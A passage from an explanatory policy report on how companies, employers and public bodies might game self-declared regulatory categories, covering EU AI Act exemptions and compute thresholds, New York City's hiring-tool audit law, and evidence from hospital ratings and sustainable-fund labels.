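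The provider must also enter the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this requirement for self-exempted systems, as part of a package to simplify the Act. Providers would still have had to write down their reasons, but an authority could have asked for them only after learning about the system some other way. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on 7 May 2026 to keep the registration requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. Parliament passed the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, and it entered into force on 27 July.

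The final regulation keeps the registration requirement, which the European Union calls "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortens the entry. A provider must still give its name, the system's name, intended purpose and status, and the exemption it relies on. It no longer has to briefly summarize its grounds for claiming the exemption or list the member states where the system is available.

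For the CV tool, the database would show that the provider claims it performs a preparatory task. That is useful to a rival, a journalist or a trade union that has seen the tool produce rankings. The summary of grounds would have shown how the provider justified the claim, and without it only an authority can find out. The list of countries would have helped a national authority identify the systems in its own market. Both deletions save the provider very little work, since it has to write out the full reasoning for its files anyway.

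The new regulation also gives providers more time. The rules on Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These include Article 6, which contains the exemptions and the duties to document and register them. The rules on safety components apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

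### What a missing entry means

The 2026 negotiations did not address a weakness in the registration of exemptions. A provider has to register an exemption only if it accepts that its system falls under Annex III and then claims to be exempt. A provider that decides Annex III never covered its system has nothing to document under Article 6 and nothing to register. The provider of the CV tool could call it "office productivity software" and leave recruitment out of its materials. If that description is false, the provider has broken the law, but it has done so without drawing attention to itself.

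Suppose 100 tools capable of sorting CVs are on sale in 2028. The database lists 30 as high-risk and 10 as exempt. The other 60 may have a different intended purpose, or their providers may have misclassified them or failed to register. This is null compliance in the sense used earlier. Nobody could calculate the law's coverage from the database, because it doesn't include the total number of such tools on sale.

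Some of the 60 could also be exempt because of their age. Under the European Union's transitional rule, a provider that has put at least one unit of a system on the market before the new requirements apply can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The rule spares companies from redesigning products they sold lawfully, and software that changes often won't stay exempt for long. Still, it gives a provider with a finished CV tool a reason to launch in November 2027 instead of January 2028, even though the risk to applicants is the same.

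National authorities can examine a system they suspect is in the wrong tier and order the provider to bring it into line with the high-risk rules. A provider can face a fine if it fails to do so, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Under the Act, fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Proving that a provider meant to avoid the rules may be difficult, for the same reason that English inspectors struggled to prove off-rolling. The provider can say that it read "preparatory" more broadly than the authority did, which may be true. Changing the brochure from "ranks candidates" to "prepares applications" without changing the code would be much better evidence of intent than the final wording.

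### How often the answer is unclear

*Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) is the best-known test of the categories on real systems. Researchers at appliedAI, a Munich organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 systems that businesses used or could use. They judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, but could not decide about the remaining 40%, which were mostly in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The Commission had expected 5% to 15% of all AI systems to be high-risk.

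If specialists with no product to sell can't decide which tier applies, a provider that picks the lower one may be acting in good faith. The 40% measures how much room the draft law left for honest disagreement, and that room also gave an excuse to anyone who wanted the lower tier.

The study used a draft of the Act that lacked the final exemptions, and its sample wasn't representative of the market. Some of appliedAI's partners are also companies that would have to follow the rules, so they had reason to stress how unclear the rules were. The Commission has since published dozens of worked examples, which should settle many of the employment cases. But Article 6(3) also added terms that people can disagree about, such as "preparatory" and "narrow". If several teams repeated the exercise with the final text, each classifying the same systems independently, the results would show whether the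 share of unclear cases has fallen.

### What a ban on high-risk uses achieves

A general chatbot is harder to classify than a CV tool because customers can use it to write poems or to reject job applicants. Under the draft of the Act that the Council agreed in December 2022, general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes would have had to meet many of the high-risk requirements. Article 4c would have exempted a system if its provider explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or accompanying information.

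The Council saw that providers could easily abuse this, so it added limits. A provider had to make the exclusion in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse also had to take "all necessary and proportionate measures" to prevent more.

The reach of the exemption depended on how strictly these limits were read. Any company whose chatbot has millions of users has reason to think that some of them will use it to screen CVs, so hardly any large provider would have qualified under a strict reading. Under a lenient reading, nearly any provider could have qualified by adding a paragraph to its instructions, which would have removed the duties from the systems that most people use. The draft left authorities and courts to choose between these readings, and it never became law.

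The final Act dropped Article 4c and moved the duties to whoever changes the purpose. Under Article 25, a customer that gives a high-risk purpose to a system not classified as high-risk may become its legal provider. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants could have to meet requirements that the chatbot's developer avoided. This puts responsibility on the party that chose the risky use, but the employer probably knows much less than the developer about how the model was trained and where it fails.

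Article 25 therefore requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one by supplying information and technical access, unless the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. Banning high-risk uses still helps to keep them out of the system's intended purpose, and it also frees the provider from having to help a customer that ignores the ban. This exemption became more valuable in 2026, when the European Union made breaches of the duty to cooperate punishable by fines.

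A ban can be a sensible precaution. A developer that has never tested its model on hiring decisions is right to tell employers not to use it for them, and the sector bans in companies' usage policies often have this purpose. But unlike the 2022 draft, the final Act does not require a company that relies on a ban to act against misuse it discovers, because Article 25 contains no such duty. The Commission partly makes up for this by insisting that the company's marketing be consistent with the ban. This would prevent a company from banning hiring decisions on one page and advertising them on another, but it could still collect subscriptions from employers who ignore the ban, as long as it didn't advertise that use.

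### Tiers for general-purpose models

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the chatbots and other products that run on them. The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", whose providers must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

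The amount of computing used to train a model is harder to redescribe than a system's intended purpose. Under the Act's preamble, the total includes fine-tuning before release and the production of synthetic training data. But the provider supplies the count, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the upper tier because of its abilities or its number of users.

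Once a model is in the upper tier, its provider has less choice over which risks to assess. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must always assess the four risks that Anthropic's compliance framework covers, including harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks that their models might pose. OpenAI signed the code three months after it dropped persuasion from its own framework, so it must still assess harmful manipulation for the EU. The assessment goes to the Commission's AI Office, and companies have to publish only a summary, and only where necessary. A scorecard that relies on public documents may therefore record a gap in a company's assessments that doesn't exist.

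Signing the code is voluntary, so a company can also choose which parts to sign. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. xAI signed only the safety chapter, objecting that other parts of the code harm innovation, and Meta refused to sign any of it. A company that doesn't sign a chapter keeps the same legal duties and has to show in some other way that it complies with the matching parts of the Act. Even signing the whole code has "limited legal effect", according to the European Union's 2026 regulation, and does not create a presumption that the company complies.

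xAI signed only the chapter with the most demanding safety commitments, so its partial signature is hard to present as an attempt to escape scrutiny of its safety work. Its published framework is a better reason for concern, because in June 2026 it still omitted persuasion, almost a year after xAI had signed that chapter, which requires companies to assess manipulation. xAI may have covered the risk in documents for the AI Office, but outsiders can't tell.

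### When the frontier moves below a threshold

California set its threshold ten times higher than the EU's. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to belong in the EU's upper tier but would not be a frontier model in California.

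In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California's threshold therefore misses some of the models that a frontier AI law would most obviously be meant to cover. Kaplan gave only an upper limit, so his figure doesn't show whether any of these models also fell below the EU's threshold.

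A fixed compute threshold stops covering models of a given ability as developers learn to reach that ability with less computing. Suppose the number of operations needed falls to a third each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched next year with 3.3 × 10²⁵, and the year after with 1.1 × 10²⁵. By the third year, the same ability would take less than 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is also below the EU's threshold. The models would be just as dangerous, and no company would have changed what it declared.

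Nothing in Kaplan's statement suggests that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid the law. A company short of computing power has strong reasons to train with less compute, with or without SB 53. Anthropic publicly supported the bill before it passed, and it disclosed the figure itself. It would also have gained little, because any large developer that has trained even one frontier model must publish a safety framework, and "most" implies that some of the 2026 models were above the limit. Models below the limit are exempt from the law's requirement for a report at release. Anthropic publishes system cards for its main models anyway, but a less forthcoming company could lawfully release such models without a report.

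If several companies' training runs stopped just short of 10²⁶ operations and few ended just above it, avoidance of the threshold would be the most likely explanation. Outsiders can't currently check for this pattern because companies rarely publish how much computing they used. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models had typically been too high, so people who relied on them may have wrongly believed that California's law covered some models.

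## What happened when New York employers judged whether their hiring tools were covered?

The EU's rules on hiring tools won't apply until December 2027, but employers in New York City have been judging whether their tools are covered by Local Law 144 since July 2023, when the city began to enforce it. The law covers automated employment decision tools, which use techniques such as machine learning to score, rank, classify or recommend people for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, and must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city publishes the text, rules and guidance in *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021).

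The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws still forbid discrimination. The duties fall on the employer, even though most employers rent these tools from software companies.

The employer is also the first to decide whether the law applies. A New York employer that decides its tool isn't covered doesn't have to tell anyone, whereas a provider that exempts its own system under the EU's rules will have to register it.

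### One tool, two sets of duties

Local Law 144 applies when a tool serves to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's own discretion. Under the city's final rule, from April 2023, that happens only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other single factor
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person

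Suppose two employers rent the same tool for scoring CVs. The first gives the score 40% of the weight when it chooses whom to interview, and gives experience and qualifications 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives 25% each to the score, experience, qualifications and a cover letter. Because the score doesn't outweigh any other factor, the second employer needs no audit and doesn't have to notify applicants. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the law could therefore protect a job seeker at one employer but not at another that uses the same tool.

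A recruiter who reads a score beside a CV may not know how much it influenced the decision, so whether the tool is covered depends largely on how the employer describes its own process. An employer can describe that process sincerely and still overlook what happens to weak candidates. K.C. Halm, a lawyer quoted in Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law*, noted that if a tool discards all but 30 of several hundred CVs before anybody reads them, the employer has arguably relied on its output alone. The city's guidance supports this reading, because it counts screening at any stage as an employment decision. But it excludes tools that search a bank of CVs or invite people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

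### What 155 students could find

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audit reports and notices as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

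| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit report and a notice. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send by email. Employers' replies revealed two audit reports that the students had missed, so there may have been others.

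Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why a search might find nothing. The right-hand column applies the city's rules to each.

| Possible reason | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but hasn't heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It uses one but has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Only if that decision is wrong |
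| It accepts that the law applies but is still waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private to limit its legal risk | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, but this explains only a missing notice |
| It has put the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the rule requires a "clear and conspicuous" place |

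Wright and colleagues introduced the term null compliance for this situation. The term describes what the public knows, not a third state between obeying the law and breaking it. Researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. If the law covered only the 18 employers that published an audit, all covered employers met the duty to publish, but if it covered all 391, fewer than 5% did. The 5% in the table is therefore a publication rate, not a compliance rate. The 18 may also include some that had no duty to publish, since one posted its audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't covered.

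### What the published audits measure

The main figure in each audit is the *impact ratio*, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the most selected group. If 50% of men and 40% of women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. For tools that give scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Under the *four-fifths rule*, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. The rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination, and Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to meet it.

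Nearly all the audits in the Cornell study looked good by this standard. Wright and colleagues counted nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, though elsewhere they say 96% were above it, which would leave about 15. They also report that auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, if not most, tools on the market break the four-fifths rule. Employers with bad results may have kept quiet, as disclosure theory predicts when outsiders can't tell whether a result exists.

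For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger collection with less favourable results. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. Of these, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit that follows the city's template has more than 20 ratios, and small groups can produce a low one by chance. The insurer The Hartford, for example, published audits for two jobs with 140 and 136 applications. Some ratios for groups of fewer than ten people were as low as 0.33, and the audit included a warning that such figures "may be volatile or meaningless". Still, many employers published low ratios despite the possible legal risk, so the public record isn't limited to favourable audits.

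Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten firms. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because some tracking software doesn't score applicants and not every large company hires in New York. The researchers also found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them to a report from the following year. The other employers may have dropped the tool, decided that the law no longer covered it, or ignored the duty to repeat the audit.

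Employers and auditors also have some choice over which applicants' data an audit uses. The city lets an employer rely on data pooled from several users of a tool if the employer contributes its own data or has never used the tool before. The pooled data need not be about the same kind of job. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, for which the city has set no standards. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another the test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Such audits still count as audits, although they don't measure how the tool treats real people.

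Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they report the group's size and selection rate. In the Cornell study, this rule removed 20% of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups. The rule exists because small samples are unreliable, which is also why American states set minimum group sizes for school ratings. But a percentage is a poor way to identify a small sample. Morgan Stanley's audit covered 263,064 applications, so the rule would have let its auditor exclude a group of more than 5,000 people, although it excluded none. In an audit of 140 applications, the rule would not allow an auditor to exclude a group of three.

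### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors to guess it. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios and report how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and in several audits the applicants without it far outnumbered those with it.

The sample audit in the city's rule shows how much this can matter. The tool selected 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%), the highest rate of any group, and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. According to a note, the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. Suppose race was unknown for all of them.

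Gerchick and colleagues calculate the worst case by assuming that everyone missing belongs to one group and was rejected. If *a* people in the group applied, *s* were selected and *x* applicants are missing, the lowest possible selection rate is:

lowest rate = s/(a + x)

If the tool selected none of the 250, the selection rate for Black applicants in the city's example is 170/640, or 26.6%. Dividing that by the white rate of 51.7% gives an impact ratio of 0.51, a clear failure. If the tool selected all 250, the ratio is 1.27. The published ratio of 0.84 is therefore consistent with anything from a serious disadvantage for Black applicants to an advantage.

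The result could change in a case much less extreme than the worst one. The ratio would fall below 0.8 if just 22 of the 250 missing people were rejected Black applicants and the white rate stayed the same. About 38 of the 250 would be Black if they had the same racial mix as everyone else.

The condition about the white rate matters because the calculation changes one group's results and holds the others fixed. If the tool had rejected all 250 and they had the same racial mix as the known applicants, every group's selection rate would fall by the same proportion and the ratio would still be 0.84. An apparent pass becomes a failure only if the missing Black applicants did worse than the missing white ones, or if rejected Black applicants were especially likely to be missing from the data.

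In the real audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure was 28%. These figures describe what is possible and don't estimate how many tools discriminate. The range would be narrower if the audits included how many of the missing applicants the tool selected. The employer or its software supplier knows that number, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

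Neither study suggests that employers arranged for the data to be missing, but the rules give them little reason to collect it. An employer that never asks applicants about race or sex has no usable historical data of its own and may use test data instead.

### How many employers avoided the law on purpose?

Some employers certainly looked for a way to avoid the law, but the evidence doesn't show how many. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some of those 23 probably don't use the kind of hiring tool the law covers. The other 365 employers did not reply, and the researchers had no power to check the answers they received.

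The best evidence that employers responded to the law's scope is the timing of decisions that Fleischer-Black reported in September 2023. Paul White, whose firm audits employers' workforce practices, said that several of his clients had put their audits aside after the city's April rule narrowed the definition. The clients explained that people were sufficiently involved in their decisions. They had evidently thought they might need an audit, and they changed their minds when the rule changed, not when their tools did. A company gaming the law's scope would act this way, but so would an honest company that learned the rule didn't cover it. Gerchick and colleagues add that, according to an earlier study of the public comments, industry lobbying had helped to shape the definition.

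Other companies considered no longer using the tool for jobs in New York. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using the tool there to comply. This isn't scope gaming, because the employer avoided the audit by changing what happened to applicants. Nobody knows whether the people who replaced the tool were any fairer. An employer that only rewrote its description of the hiring process would have avoided the same audit without changing anything for applicants.

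Several auditors said they had clients who went further, paying for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declining to post the results. If the auditors were right about the tools, those clients broke the law. They had a financial motive, because a discrimination case that relied on a published ratio could cost far more than the largest possible fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. But the interviews don't show how many clients did this, and auditors have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

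### The state's audit and the city's response

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read the city's procedures, made test calls to its complaints line and reviewed the city's check of 32 companies. The city had found one problem among the 32, while the auditors found at least 17, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

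Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies were already known to have published bias audits, and were identified from the work of Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The check therefore left out employers that had published nothing, whose status is unclear. The 17 problems were only potential violations, and one company could have had several. They concerned the quality and data of the audits, the independence of the auditors and the way companies had posted the results. The finding is good evidence that the city checked poorly, but it can't show how many employers wrongly decided they were outside the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

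The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and received very few. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls never reached the responsible agency, and Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Fixing the phone line would solve only part of the problem, because job seekers who receive no notice have little reason to suspect that a tool was involved. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, note that the city did not consistently consult its technology office when deciding whether the law covered a tool.

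Sources disagree about whether the agency can investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to do so, while Timko and Schmidt report that auditors found it can but rarely does. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because an agency that waits for complaints and doesn't examine silent employers would see little evidence of violations even if they were common. The city fully accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations, and agreed to check whether employers renew their audits each year and to ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

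The agency has since become more assertive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission, a larger budget and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. If the agency requested these inventories from employers that have disclosed nothing, it could begin to distinguish those that use no covered tool from those that have misjudged or ignored the law.

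The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees. If the study counts both the tools that employers consider exempt and those they have had audited, it could provide the denominator that Wright and colleagues lacked.

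## How far does the record of hospitals, schools and universities carry over to AI?

Hospitals, schools and universities gamed their ratings in some places and not in others, so their record is a guide to AI only if we know why. Bevan and Hood (2006) examined this question for England's National Health Service in *What's Measured Is What Matters*. From 2001 the government gave hospital trusts, ambulance trusts and other health service bodies a yearly star rating based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers of bodies that did badly faced public shaming and a higher risk of being fired.

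Bevan and Hood expected the extent of gaming to depend on "a mixture of motive and opportunity". They also described an "audit hole", in which nobody systematically checked the figures, although many came from the bodies being assessed. Their account suggests that gaming is likely where an organisation has a real stake in the result, some discretion over what counts, and little reason to fear a check.

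### What makes gaming likely

England's ambulance trusts met all three conditions. Their target was to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The definition of such an emergency was so loose that some trusts put under 10% of their calls in this category and others put over 50%. Inspectors found evidence that a third of trusts had "corrected" their response times. In an accurate record, the number of calls falls unevenly as response times get longer. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implies that staff had recorded responses of between eight and nine minutes as faster than they were.

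At another trust, a major hospital met its target without altering the figures. It cut waiting times for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and that is probably an undercount.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no published star ratings or direct sanctions, so comparing them with England gives a rough test of how much the stakes mattered. In March 2003 England reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10%, 16% and 22% of the waiting list in the other three countries. High stakes evidently changed what English hospitals reported, and probably much of what they did. But official figures for 2004/05 put 96% of emergency patients within the four-hour limit, while only 77% of patients in a survey said they were within it.

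Even under this pressure, the studies that Bevan and Hood cite found gaming at only 7% to 33% of organisations. Bevan and Hood distinguish "honest triers", who don't advertise their failures but don't manipulate the data either, from "reactive gamers", who broadly share the aims of the rating but game it when they have reason and opportunity. An official who sees only that a trust has met its target can't tell which kind of manager runs it. Bevan and Hood also feared that honest managers would learn that honesty put them at a disadvantage and start gaming too.

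Institutions can game a measure even when no job or fine is at stake. Some American law schools steered weaker applicants into part-time programmes that a magazine ranking ignored, though they risked only their place in that ranking.

| Condition | AI scorecards | Legal risk tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Real stakes | Moderate: a grade affects reputation but brings no fine | High: a higher tier brings costly duties, and breaches of the EU's rules can bring large fines |
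| Discretion | Wide: companies write their own frameworks and choose which tests to publish | Wide where the tier depends on intended purpose, narrow where it depends on training compute |
| Weak checking | Raters can compare published documents but can't see unpublished tests | Authorities can demand documents, but may not know which undeclared systems to ask about |

The case for expecting gaming is therefore stronger for legal tiers than for scorecards, and strongest where a tier depends on how a company describes its own product. New York's hiring law comes closest to the ambulance case, except that publishing a bad audit could cost an employer more than the fine for not publishing one. Scorecards give companies a weaker motive for gaming, and some kinds are risky because anyone can notice a deleted heading. A company that wanted a better grade would do better to be selective about its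 tests.

### Do companies respond to ratings?

All this assumes that AI companies care about their ratings. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010), the standard study of whether companies do, followed several hundred firms that received environmental ratings from an agency serving ethical investors. Chatterji and Toffel expected poorly rated firms to respond most strongly, especially if they could improve cheaply or had more to gain. To separate the effect of a rating from other pressures on a firm, they used the point at which the agency widened the scope of its ratings.

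Firms do seem to respond to ratings. Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* reports that firms with poor ratings tend to cut their toxic emissions more than firms with good ratings or none. It adds that a firm may respond more when raters cover more of its peers, as AI raters now do. A cut in toxic emissions is a real improvement, so evidence that firms respond to ratings is not by itself evidence that they game them.

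A good rating can also lead a firm to do less. In the early 1990s the rating agency KLD began labeling companies as generous if they gave at least 1.5% of pretax profits to charity. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos report in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that companies with the label then cut their giving by about a quarter, from over 2% of profits to about 1.5%. Companies below the line did not respond. Lewis and Carlos think managers feared that shareholders would see the label as a sign of waste. Managers may instead have seen no point in giving more than the label required, which Bevan and Hood call a threshold effect. An average of about 1.5% fits either explanation, because firms trying to lose the label should have ended up just below 1.5% and firms giving only enough to keep it just above.

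There is less evidence on AI companies. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their dealings with regulators. In the clearest example, Meta tested 27 private variants on a capability leaderboard before it released Llama 4. This shows how hard a company will work for a ranking that customers read, but customers may not read safety grades.

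SaferAI's scores give some reason to doubt that safety ratings have had much influence so far. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Some of those points look easy to earn. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk is zero, and only Anthropic describes a similar post in detail. Chatterji and Toffel's reasoning implies that companies with poor scores should pick up such points early, and they had already had a chance to do so because SaferAI had published earlier ratings. But companies may have other reasons not to act, such as the legal liability that a written commitment can create.

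### Investment funds that chose their own label

European investment funds match the legal tiers more closely than hospitals do, because fund managers classified their own products under a vague definition. Under the EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation, which took effect in March 2021, a fund that promotes environmental or social characteristics falls under Article 8, which the industry calls "light green". A fund with sustainable investment as its objective falls under Article 9, or "dark green", and the rest fall under Article 6. Managers state the category in the fund's prospectus.

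At first, nearly all the funds that changed labels moved to greener ones. In the second quarter of 2022, according to Morningstar's *713 Funds Alter SFDR Status in Just Three Months*, 696 funds moved up a category and 16 moved down. Then the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, clarified a year-old answer from the European Commission, specifying that an Article 9 fund may hold only sustainable investments, apart from cash and hedges. Stricter disclosure rules were also due on 1 January 2023.

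| Period | Funds that moved from Article 9 to Article 8 |
|---|---|
| April to June 2022 | 16 at most |
| July to September 2022 | 41 |
| October 2022 to early January 2023 | 307 |
| Rest of the first quarter of 2023 | 14 |

The figure of 41 comes from EFAMA, the European fund managers' association, which took it from Morningstar. The January edition of Morningstar's *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds* (2023) reports that the 307 funds held €175 billion, or 40% of all the money in Article 9 funds. The May edition puts the total from July 2022 to March 2023 at more than 350 funds and over €200 billion.

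If managers gamed the labels, they did so when they first chose them, and the downgrades corrected it. Managers had a motive to choose Article 9, the greener label. In the second quarter of 2022, investors took €30.3 billion out of Article 8 funds and put €5.9 billion into Article 9 funds. After the downgrades, growth slowed at the actively managed funds that had lost the Article 9 label. Only 36 of the Article 9 funds in Morningstar's sample aimed to hold 100% sustainable investments.

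But many of the downgrades have a good innocent explanation. About 41% of the downgraded funds were passive, and nearly all of those tracked climate benchmarks that follow EU standards. The standards require a carbon footprint at least 30% or 50% below that of the wider market, but they don't require every holding to count as a sustainable investment. Some managers said they would return to Article 9 if the regulator confirmed that such funds qualified. Norway's DNB kept its label while it waited for an answer. In April 2023 the Commission confirmed that these funds qualify without being 100% sustainable, so around four in ten of the downgraded funds had probably been in the right category all along.

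The remaining funds were mostly broad portfolios of shares or bonds, and their original label is harder to defend. Even so, Morningstar's *ESG Fund Downgrade Accelerates* attributes the downgrades to regulatory change, uncertainty over what counts as sustainable, and caution among managers, who also feared accusations of greenwashing. The figures don't show whether a manager had exaggerated or had read an unclear rule generously and then become more cautious.

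Few funds changed category in the first months after the clarification, and most of the changes came as managers prepared the documents for the January deadline. This timing still suggests that self-chosen labels can stay in place for a long time under a vague rule and then change within months once managers have to justify them in writing. The EU's high-risk tier for AI has a similar deadline in December 2027, but the incentive is the opposite, because fund managers gained customers by claiming the demanding category and AI providers save money by avoiding it.

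### Where the comparison is weak

The studies of hospitals and schools detected gaming by comparing hundreds or thousands of organisations, but the AI Safety Index covers only nine companies. If each company were as likely to game as an English health service body, the chance that none of the nine did so would be 52% at a gaming rate of 7%, and 3% at a rate of 33%. The older record is therefore compatible with no gaming among the leading AI companies, and also with three companies doing it. However, a rater can read every version of nine companies' frameworks, while nobody could examine all of England's 600 or so health service bodies that closely.

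The Index also differs from most of the older ratings in relying on expert judgement. A Texas school could work out how many exemptions would lift it into the next category, but an AI company can't predict how seven reviewers will react to a missing risk. Bevan and Hood argue that telling managers exactly how their performance will be measured "almost invites" gaming. By that reasoning, the Index encourages less gaming than SaferAI's published weights, and legal tiers with fixed definitions encourage the most.

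Chong and colleagues could add palliative patients back into the death rate in Canada because the hospitals had a record of every patient. There is no complete list of AI risks. Researchers still disagree about which dangers are serious, so honest companies will leave out different ones, and nobody can recalculate a company's score with everything it omitted put back. This makes gaming easier to hide and an innocent explanation more plausible.

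AI models also change much faster than hospitals do. A change of scope usually arrives with a new model, new tests and sometimes a new edition of the scorecard, so the effect of the new scope is hard to isolate. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment unless the company publishes a log of its changes with reasons. AI companies have also had less time to learn how the ratings work. But American doctors' practices became more selective about their patient surveys only after they had seen their results, while an AI company knows its test results before it decides what to publish.

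### Telling gaming from honest scoping

| What to examine | Pattern that suggests gaming | Innocent way to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The declared scope changes around a new rule or rating, but the product stays the same | The organisation has only just learned what the rule means |
| Results among excluded cases | They are much worse than the results that count | The excluded cases differ in kind, as palliative patients do |
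| Clustering at a threshold | Many cases fall just on the favourable side and few just beyond it | Staff worked harder on borderline cases |
| Published reasons | They appear only with the exclusion or after it | Nobody had asked for reasons before |
| Direction | Every exclusion raises the score | The weakest categories are also the hardest to measure |

Every pattern in the table has an innocent explanation, so no single one is enough to show gaming. The fund downgrades fit the pattern for timing, for instance, but many of the managers were following what they believed was the law. Clustering is most persuasive when someone can inspect the individual records. Waiting times in England's emergency departments clustered at the four-hour limit, and doctors reported that hospitals had brought in extra staff during the weeks of measurement. Patients were seen sooner as a result, at least in those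 weeks, whereas altering a recorded ambulance time helped nobody.

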